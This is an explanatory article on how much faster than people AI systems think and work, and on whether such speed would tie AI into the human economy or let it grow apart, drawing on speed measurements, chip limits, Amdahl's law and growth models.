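# Fast machine minds and slow people: would much faster AI join the human economy or grow apart from it?

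## What does it mean for a machine mind to be faster than a person?

A machine mind is a computer system that does work people do by thinking, such as reading a contract, planning a building or finding the fault in a program. It is faster than a person when it finishes the same thinking in less time. Much of the early writing on such minds concerned an imaginary brain emulation, or "em", a software copy of a particular human brain that could run faster or slower than the original. AI systems have since made part of this case real, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a wide gap in speed would do to the slower people. If one worker in an economy thought a thousand times as fast as the rest, for example, the others might gain from it or might drop out of the economy.

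There is some support both for the view that much faster AI would join the human economy and for the view that it would grow apart from it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks readers to imagine colleagues who respond very slowly, and argues that speeding them up would raise the reader's own output. He also describes a society of software minds whose computers keep improving. For a while, people outside can record its affairs and study them in slow motion, with a growing lag. Later they cannot follow at all and have little left to contribute. People benefit from faster colleagues because they get answers sooner, but a fast mind that has to wait for a person's answer has a reason to look for it elsewhere.

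### Serial speed, throughput and quality

When people call a mind fast, they conflate several kinds of improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished them in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far beyond human ability, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site, summarizes each in a sentence. *Speed superintelligence* describes a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. *Collective superintelligence* describes a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind. *Quality superintelligence* describes a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

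Katja Grace led an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. In one of the group's posts, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), she writes that a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Baking a cake faster corresponds to serial speed, the rate at which one mind completes steps that must follow one another. Baking more cakes corresponds to throughput, the total work that all running copies do per hour. Baking better cakes corresponds to quality, which includes work that an ordinary person could not do in practice however long they had.

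In theory, 1,000 copies of a mind working at human speed have the same throughput as a single mind running 1,000 times as fast. If a job that needs 1,000 hours of human thought consists of separate one-hour pieces, such as insurance claims to check, either arrangement finishes it in an hour. If each step depends on the one before, as in a long mathematical argument, the fast mind still needs an hour, but the copies need 1,000 hours because only one can work at a time. Splitting work among copies that run at the same time is called parallelism, and it saves time only when parts of the job can be done independently.

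Most jobs fall somewhere in between. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one person would. Groups also lose time to communication. Grace infers that a sped-up mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. She then raises a counterexample, that the members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, and replies that one fast mind could try varied approaches at different times.

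That reply assumes that the fast mind contains the variety. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025) treat a lack of variety among AI researchers as a real difficulty, but assume it away for the sake of a thought experiment. They imagine an ordinary AI company with about 4,000 research staff and a year to work. One rival has the same total computing power but only 800 staff, a week to work, and nobody better than the ordinary company's median researcher. Another rival is automated and has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast.

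Nobody has run the experiment, but Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the hobbled one achieves, and that the automated company would make progress about 20 times as fast as the ordinary one. The automated company has 2,500 times as many researcher-hours as the ordinary one, so if they are right, multiplying copies by speed would overestimate its progress by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of the gap arises because they discount headcount heavily, counting the growth from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers as roughly a threefold gain, about the same as the growth from 800 to 4,000.

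Quality is harder to quantify than speed. In the mailing-list post *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would be a superintelligence if it were sped up enough. Hutter's essay gives a reason to doubt that a dog's brain would be, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Hutter also considers a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player gains nothing from extra speed except shorter games.

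In richer problems, more thinking time improves decisions, because many search and planning programs return better answers the longer they run, though in realistic settings the improvement often levels off. But if a mind speeds up and its surroundings do not, it receives less new information per hour of its own thinking. In Hutter's analysis, its decisions therefore become better reasoned but less informed.

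### The speed ratio

The speed ratio, k, is the time a person takes to complete a chain of mental steps divided by the time an AI takes to complete the same chain. At k = 1 they take the same time, and at k = 0.5 the AI takes twice as long. In any period of clock time, the AI does as much thinking as a person would do in k times that period.

| Speed ratio (k) | One minute | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
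| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 10 days |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 6 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | about 7 days | 1.1 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 114 years | about 2,700 years |

At k = 10,000, if a person takes a minute to answer a message, the machine mind waits for about a week of its own thinking time.

*On the potential of superfast minds*, a post by the blogger Milan, quotes Bostrom's illustration of the same ratio. A friend drops a teacup, and a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person's watches it fall towards the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so at that ratio the fall would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter.) Bostrom reckons such a mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

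The thesis is a more doubtful example than the book, because it may depend on experiments, interviews or a supervisor's comments, which still happen at their usual pace. A slow step that limits the speed of the whole process is called a bottleneck, and k measures only the speed of the thinking before and after it.

Published speed figures often include factors other than speed of thought. Greenblatt and Lifland's 50 includes a factor of three because AIs work around the clock, plus an allowance for better coordination, so the speed of thought alone is about 17 at most. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists speed separately when he defines "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Such an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs in millions of copies, and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, within limits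 set by the response time of the physical world and of other software. Later, Amodei writes in a single sentence that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people and that they would take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. These figures cannot all be the value of k for the same work.

### From integration to isolation

The value of k does not determine whether fast minds and slow people would do business together. In an integrated economy, people and AIs supply, buy from or own much of what the other side produces. In an isolated one, AIs trade mostly with one another, and little depends on human work or choices. These are two ends of a scale, and an economy can move toward isolation even if no one cuts existing ties. Suppose that trade between people and AIs doubles, from 50 units a year to 100, while trade among AIs grows from 50 to 5,000. People do more business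 with AIs than before, but their share of all the AIs' trade has fallen from half to about 2 percent. The extreme form of isolation is autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, which the economist Robin Hanson has long regarded as a futurist's dream.

Even if machine minds and people did not trade with each other, they could still compete for land and electricity. Hutter contrasts computers that improve within a fixed amount of matter, which outsiders could watch from a safe distance, with computers that take over more and more matter and soon compete with people for resources.

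People are connected to an economy in at least three ways: through their work, their purchases and sales, and their ownership of businesses, land and other capital. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, gives rough figures for the United States. Pay for labour takes about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. These figures overlap because the first measures how income is paid out and the second how it is spent. Most of the income that does not go to labour goes to owners. At present these connections support one another, since most consumers have money to spend only because they can do useful work.

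People can also have one connection to the economy, such as ownership, without another, such as work. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages can fall as fast as computer prices once machines do most jobs, but consumption per person can still rise rapidly if people own a fixed fraction of capital. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which people stay rich in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, while almost all economic activity comes to serve AI operations. Those people can still buy what they want, but their purchases no longer have much influence on the economy. Conversely, a courier who carries parcels for AI-run firms in which no person holds a share has work but no ownership.

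Whether work survives depends a good deal on whether fast minds complement people or substitute for them. Complements raise each other's value. If an AI drafts a hundred bridge designs a day, an engineer who can inspect them becomes more valuable. Substitutes can replace each other, as when the same AI takes over from the engineer who used to draft the designs. Hanson's model contains both effects, since doing one job better makes every other job more worth doing well, but a machine that takes a job displaces the person who did it. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that politics is at stake as well as pay, because people who complement machines stay indispensable and keep their bargaining power, while people whom machines replace lose it.

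Price matters as well as speed. The running cost, R, is the hardware and energy cost of running one AI copy for an hour. Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary researcher needs about ten H100s, a type of AI chip, to think at 50 times human speed and a fifth of one to think at human speed, so each human-equivalent hour of thought takes the same amount of hardware. On those figures, a customer who pays for the fast version gets the answer sooner for the same hardware cost.

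### Why k varies from task to task

No single k covers all work, because the ratio depends on the system and the task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents, which operate a computer by themselves, took 88.3 percent less time than people on a set of office jobs, a k of about 8.5, though their work was worse. On small web-page chores such as setting a filter, *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that even the fastest set-up tested took 3.7 times as long as a person, a k of about 0.27. Results can also differ within one set of tests. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that people beat every agent at video games that do not pause while the player thinks, but lost badly to the best agent on timed web tasks with detailed instructions.

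Even the 8.5 figure reflects differences in method as well as serial speed. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied wrote programs for nearly everything, while people clicked through menus and looked at the screen, so the two groups did not complete the same chain of steps. That may hardly matter to an employer who wants the job finished, but it matters more when predicting how an agent will do on the next job, which may have no programmable shortcut. An office whose AI drafts a report in an eighth of the usual time may still do better to have a person fill in the web form that submits it.

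## How much faster than people are AI systems now, and what limits them?

Calculating k requires a human speed as well as a machine speed, and the human speeds that are easiest to measure involve language. An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, a narrator speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners says about 160, and an adult reading silently covers roughly 240. AI systems that write text are much faster than all three, but how much faster depends on which rate is used, and none of these rates is quite the speed of thought.

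### Human information rates

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the speed of very different human activities on one scale, bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million, so the answers carry about 20 bits. A player takes a few seconds to think of the thing, which is a rate of 10 bits a second or less. Typing has about the same rate. A typist at 120 words a minute makes about 10 keystrokes a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

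Information rates are similar when the task needs little movement. One record holder studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver took in about 65 bits at just under 12 bits a second. Top players of the video games Tetris and StarCraft manage about 7 and 10 bits a second, respectively. Zheng and Meister conclude that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather about a billion.

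Ten bits a second is a round figure for a wide range of rates. Their own list runs from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, uses the same evidence to estimate tens of bits a second, with a ceiling of 50. Angle writes for Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the higher figure, but the rates for speech and reading do support it. The choice makes a real difference to k, because a machine that writes 375 bits of English a second is 38 times as fast as a person at 10 bits a second but less than 8 times as fast as a person at 50.

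Other critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what a brain does. It counts only choices that change the result of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister answer the objection about unconscious processing with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex reorganized itself, but it learned only that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to two bits.

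That example concerns what a brain stores over months and does not measure the computation between the eye and the hand. The 10 bits a second is therefore best understood as a rate of output. The usual speed figures for AI also measure output rather than the computation behind it.

### How fast models write

The language models behind chatbots and most AI agents write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes 45 to 49 tokens a second, depending on the setting, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm listed it at 54 soon after its release in September 2026 and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 69 the same month. Both companies have since released newer versions. Some models also have faster versions that cost more or have limited access. Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens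 a second and has a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Specialized chips are much faster. OpenAI offers a few customers its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed, on chips from Cerebras (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Chieng's *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (2026) gives speeds of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second or more for very large models, with the open model Kimi K3 as the example. Cerebras is aiming for 5,000 on the largest models and 10,000 on some smaller ones in 2027.

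At 0.75 words per token, a model that generates 100 tokens a second writes 4,500 words a minute, about 19 times a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Tokens a second | Example | Words a minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary service | 2,250 | 9 |
| 69 | Claude Fable 5.1, ordinary service | about 3,100 | 13 |
| 750 | GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, at most | 33,750 | 141 |
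| 2,000 | Kimi K3 on Cerebras chips | 90,000 | 375 |
| 5,000 | Cerebras's 2027 target for the largest models | 225,000 | 938 |

The last column does not measure k, partly because models write a great deal that people would not. Many now reason in text before they answer, and users can choose how much. On its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 3.1 minutes on an average task in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests and scores 43. On its highest, it takes 19.2 minutes and scores 57. The output speed hardly differs between the two settings, so nearly all the extra time goes on extra text. At 45 tokens a second, 19.2 minutes comes to about 39,000 words, and a skilled person would seldom need that many words of notes for one task. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words.

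A response can also take much longer than the time spent writing its tokens. VentureBeat reported that Cerebras was running another large model, Kimi K2.6, at close to 1,000 tokens a second, but that a 500-token response took 5.6 seconds in total. Writing 500 tokens at that speed takes about half a second, so the other five seconds presumably went on processing the prompt and reasoning.

In other respects, the comparison with reading speed understates the model's advantage. A model drafting a contract is writing, and people write far more slowly than they read. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 38 times as fast as a copy typist working at 120 words a minute, and few lawyers draft that quickly. Models can also process the tokens of a prompt in parallel instead of one after another. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to a million tokens of input, which a person would need about 52 hours to read.

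### Timing the same work

A more direct test is to time people and AI agents on the same job. The office study by Wang and colleagues did this to get the k of about 8.5. That figure covers only tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, so that an agent that gave up early would not count as fast. Including the failures hardly changes the figure.

The agents also took 96.4 percent fewer actions, or about one for every 28 a person took. If they needed about an eighth of the time, each of their actions took roughly three times as long as a human one. They finished sooner because one of their programs could replace many clicks. Faster output would shorten their time further, but output speed had little to do with their lead.

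People charged an average of $24.79 a task. Wang and colleagues expect large savings once agents' work is good enough, though they say someone may still have to check it. Failures also waste time. Suppose an agent takes seven minutes to attempt a job that takes a person an hour, but fails half the time, and the person then has to do the job. Even if every failure is obvious at once, the job takes 37 minutes on average, which is 1.6 times as fast as the person working alone, rather than 8.6 times.

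Newer agents attempt longer jobs and can be slow at them. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes a task and gets 72.6 percent right. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and got 65.7 percent. We can't calculate k from these figures without human times for the same tasks. Both models write at around 50 tokens a second in their ordinary form, so Astra probably saved most of the time by taking shorter or fewer steps. Individual steps can still be slow, as they were on ComponentBench's web-page chores.

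These timings are different from the "time horizons" published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in ten minutes, which would make k 60, or in twenty hours, which would make k 0.5. A rising horizon means that models can do longer tasks, which affects what people can hand over to them, but it doesn't measure how quickly the models work.

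### Why clock rates mislead

Some people put k in the millions by comparing clock rates. Connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, which is at least 10 million times as fast. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the AI forecasting institute Epoch, argued against this comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip.

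Erdil argues that one tick is far too short for any useful piece of an AI's work. On the A100, the chip before the H100, even fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of learned numbers with the numbers that represent the text so far. An A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to make good use of the chip.

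A typical large model had around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to run in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications took 20 milliseconds per token, or about 28 million clock cycles. Each token depends on the one before it, so the model could write at most 50 tokens per second in a single sequence. The chip could serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, which raised total throughput but did not make any one sequence faster. Erdil concluded that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at working in parallel.

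Several readers disagreed. One argued that what matters is how fast a system solves problems, and that AI has been far faster than people at every task it has managed to do. Erdil replied that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time, and IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at Garry Kasparov's level at normal speed. Erdil also suspected that the claim was circular, since people tend to say that AI has mastered a task only once it does the task quickly. The chess example shows that a machine can be as good as a person but slower, though in chess this didn't last long because ordinary computers soon caught up.

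Fifty tokens a second is no longer a limit. That figure depended on the chips of the time and on the assumption that operators want every chip fully busy to keep costs down. With 200 steps at the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second, though most of the chip's capacity would go unused. Many leading models still run at around 50 tokens a second in their ordinary form because their operators balance speed against price.

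Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out that trade-off in detail. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the learned numbers in its tables, out of memory. Spreading the model over more chips divides up the reading, but the chips must then exchange results several times in every layer, and that wait grows with the number of chips. In a simple version of the model, when the number of simultaneous requests is well chosen,

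time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, h the delay of one hop between chips, N the number of chips, M the size of the parameters and B the speed at which one chip reads its memory.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes, and 80 layers with four exchanges each. If a hop takes one microsecond and each chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, as an H100 does, four chips produce about 90 tokens a second and 26 produce about 236. With 100 chips, the speed falls to about 160 because the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another. Beyond a certain point, then, an operator cannot increase serial speed by buying more hardware of this kind. Going from 4 chips to 26 also uses about two and a half times as much chip time per token. Real services were close to these numbers; Erdil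 cites about 150 tokens a second as the fastest offer for a model of this size on Nvidia chips.

Cerebras gets past that limit by storing the parameters on the chip itself and splitting the model across many chips. Each chip is a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters never have to travel from separate memory. Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion parameters in 93 layers, at roughly 16 gigabytes a layer. Chieng describes how Cerebras puts one or two whole layers on each of 59 wafers and passes only the intermediate results from one wafer to the next, at about 2 microseconds a hop. The 58 hops add up to a little over a tenth of a millisecond per token. To keep the wafers busy, each one works on a different user's request at any moment. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considers such speeds impossible for accelerators that keep their parameters in separate memory.

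Software can also speed up generation. In speculative decoding, which Cerebras uses, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This loosens the strict token-by-token sequence described in Erdil's post. But communication between wafers is still a constraint. SemiAnalysis puts the delay at 3 microseconds and considers it a bottleneck that keeps Cerebras from splitting a single layer across several wafers.

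A higher clock rate makes a chip faster when everything else stays the same. The newest Cerebras wafer is the previous one with its clock doubled from about 1.4 to 2.8 billion ticks a second, as the technology site Gear Live reported, and the company rates the new system at up to twice the speed of the old one. But clock rates can't show how a chip's speed compares with a brain's, because the two do different amounts of work per tick.

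### Limits outside the computer

In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run about a million times as fast as a brain, at enormous expense. Erdil objected that such hardware would cover a couple of square kilometres, and that light takes over three microseconds to cross one kilometre, which limits the rate to about 300,000 steps a second. The engineer then proposed many small chips with optical links, and Erdil replied that the delay per token would be much the same, but neither had a design to test.

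In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, the philosopher and futurist Sandberg (2018) argues that computing could in principle become much faster. Switches in today's chips could run about 100,000 times faster before they started to break chemical bonds. Communication has much less room to improve, because signals already travel at or near the speed of light. In optical fibre they move at about 70 percent of it, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least 53 milliseconds. For a mind 1,000 times faster than a human's, that is 53 seconds of thinking time, and for one a million times faster, it is about 15 hours. A very fast mind therefore has to be physically small, or its parts will be out of touch with one another for long stretches of its own time.

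Moving things is slower still. Motors, valves and robot arms, which engineers call actuators, take time to respond, and many take longer in proportion to their size. If an arm needs half a second to reach a switch, the delay for a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person's (k = 1,000) is equivalent to a person waiting more than eight minutes.

Sensors also limit speed, because they receive only so much signal per moment. If a light sensor receives 10,000 photons, or particles of light, in a millisecond, the count varies by about 100, or 1 percent, because photons arrive at random. A faster mind that takes a reading every microsecond, a thousand times as often, gets about 10 photons each time. That count varies by about 3, or roughly 30 percent, so each reading is much less reliable. Sandberg infers that fast computation suits small systems in surroundings with strong signals much better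 than large systems with weak and uncertain signals.

Extra speed can also stop being useful once a system is fast enough for its task. A car's airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to deploy the airbag, which then needs time to inflate however fast the controller is. Dedicated electronics could meet that deadline in the early 1970s, and according to Sandberg, faster chips since then have mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

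A mathematical proof has almost none of these constraints. It needs no measurements or moving parts, and a computer can check the result. If a proof takes a person 1,000 hours of thought, an equally able AI with a k of 100 needs 10 hours, so the whole job is also 100 times faster.

A clinical trial, by contrast, might take six months to design and analyse and two years to follow its patients. The same AI cuts the six months to less than two days, but the follow-up still takes two years because the patients' illnesses run their usual course. The ratio for the whole job is 1.25, and a k of a million would not noticeably improve it. For a building with three months of drawings and eighteen months on site, the ratio is lower, about 1.17, because faster design does not make concrete harden sooner. A better plan might shorten the slow part, for example with a blood test that shows within weeks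 whether a drug is working, or with prefabricated walls. Finding such a plan depends on the quality of the thinking as well as its speed, and someone would still have to show that the blood test is reliable, which may take another trial.

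## Does speeding up part of the work speed up the rest?

In the clinical trial described above, an AI a hundred times as fast as a person made the whole job only about a quarter faster, because following the patients still took two years. The same arithmetic applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part. Suppose the job originally takes one unit of time, and an AI does a share p of it k times as fast as a person would. That share now takes p/k and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole job runs

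1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers with many processors. In the clinical trial, p was 0.2, or six months out of thirty.

If p is 0.9 and k is 50, the job takes 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118 of its original time, so it runs about 8.5 times as fast. With an infinitely fast AI it would run 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth of the work would still take as long as before.

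| Share done by AI (p) | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 1,000 | No limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

If an AI does 90% of a job, raising its speed from 50 to 1,000 times that of people shortens the job by about a seventh. Keeping its speed at 50 times and raising its share of the job to 99% shortens the job by about three quarters. Once an AI is much faster than people, widening the range of work it does usually saves more time than speeding it up further.

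Amdahl's law gives the time for one job, but total output also depends on what people do with the time they save. Suppose a lawyer spends nine hours drafting each contract and one hour advising the client. If drafting becomes instant, the lawyer can serve ten clients in the time that one used to take, so output rises tenfold if there are enough clients.

The gain from speeding up one step can be far smaller when someone else does the slow part. Suppose a team of programmers submits 90 changes a week to reviewers who can check 100, and AI tools double the submissions to 180. The company now finishes 100 changes a week instead of 90, a gain of 11 percent, and the backlog grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks, 800 changes are in the queue and a new one waits eight weeks for review, so each change takes longer to finish than it did before the team had AI tools, even though it is written faster.

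### From one job to a whole economy

Economists describe an economy's output with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. One common type has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If A is the work that AI does and H the work that people do, a simple CES function is

Y = [0.5 A^r + 0.5 H^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output. A measures throughput, so either faster AIs or more of them can raise it. The number r sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − r). When σ is below 1, which means that r is negative, AI and human work are complements. When it is above 1, they are substitutes.

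A and H both start at 1, so output is also 1. In a competitive market, people earn for each unit of work what one more unit would add to output, which here is 0.5 × (Y/H)^(1 − r). The wage therefore starts at 0.5, which gives people half of output.

If r is −1 and the amount of AI work grows without limit, the AI term in the brackets shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, which is only double its starting level. The wage rises from 0.5 toward 2, so people receive nearly all of the output. An extra unit of AI work is worth almost nothing because AI work is so plentiful, while every unit of output still needs some human work.

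If r is 0.5 and A rises to 100, output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or 30.25. The wage rises to 2.75, more than in the previous case, but the human share of output falls from 50 percent to 9 percent.

| r | σ | Output when A = 100 | Wage | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | almost 100% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| close to 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
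| 1 | unlimited | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

The amount of AI work is the same in every row, and only the ease of substitution differs. Extra speed makes little difference by comparison when the two kinds of work are complements. At r = −1, going from 100 units of AI work to a million raises output from 1.98 to 2.00. The ease of substitution also determines how much output the economy would lose if everyone stopped working. Output would fall to zero at r = −1, but only by 17 percent, from 30.25 to 25, at r = 0.5.

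The model holds r and the division between A and H fixed, but both could change. If copies of an AI learn to do the slow work that only people could do before, that work moves from H to A, and people's labor loses the scarcity that kept their wages up.

### Weak links and economic growth

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly often describe the economy as a chain of tasks whose total output is limited by its "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth still stayed at around 2 percent a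 year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built an early model of AI in which machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Growth can in principle become explosive if machines take over every task. Until then, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the sectors that are hardest to improve hold growth back.

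Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's limit, with share of cost replacing share of time. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in that work raises output by about 19 percent (the paper gives 18). The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

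The formula probably understates the gain, because it keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed. If machines did half of all paid work, the people who had done it could look for jobs in the other half. If they raised the output of the remaining tasks by 20 percent, the total gain would be about 43 percent instead of 19. How much of this would happen depends on how well people can switch to the remaining jobs, for example whether a former accountant can wire a house or look after a patient with dementia.

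Historical evidence also suggests that the range of automated work has mattered more than the speed of the machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had improved as they did but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. In terms of Amdahl's law, most of the benefit came from raising p. The estimate depends on their σ and on their use of ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

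In their model of the future, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always have to do just 5 percent of tasks and σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent multiplies output by only about 3.6. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent.

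*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Some critics accept the bottlenecks but dispute the timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to reach more tasks sooner, raising growth to at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario in a later version of the Jones and Tonetti paper. A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes, allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

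Another reply is that a firm can hand a slow step to a machine, do it less often or reorganize the work so that nobody needs it. For example, a company can stop asking a manager to approve small purchases. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways to do a task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox, but their list of tasks is fixed and every task on it is essential, so no task can be dropped. Software development is a good test of both positions because it adopted AI early and leaves a record of every stage.

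### Whether faster coding produces more software

Controlled trials show that the benefit of AI varies widely even within a single stage. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) brings together the best-known results. In one laboratory experiment, developers with an AI assistant finished a small, well-defined programming task 55.8 percent faster. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and the less experienced developers gained most. But when METR tested 16 experienced developers on programs they knew well, their tasks took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025. The developers had expected the tools to save more than 20 percent of their time.

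METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, though both margins of error include zero. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

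Even a reliable figure for time per task would not show how much more software reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. A developer writes lines of code in files, saves a batch of changes as a "commit", and then opens a "pull request" asking others to review the changes and add them to the program. A finished version that users can install is a "release".

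| Increase in weekly output | With autocomplete | With interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits files under the developer's supervision. Together with autonomous agents, these tools increased commits by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. AI's wordy style may partly explain the number of lines, but it can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

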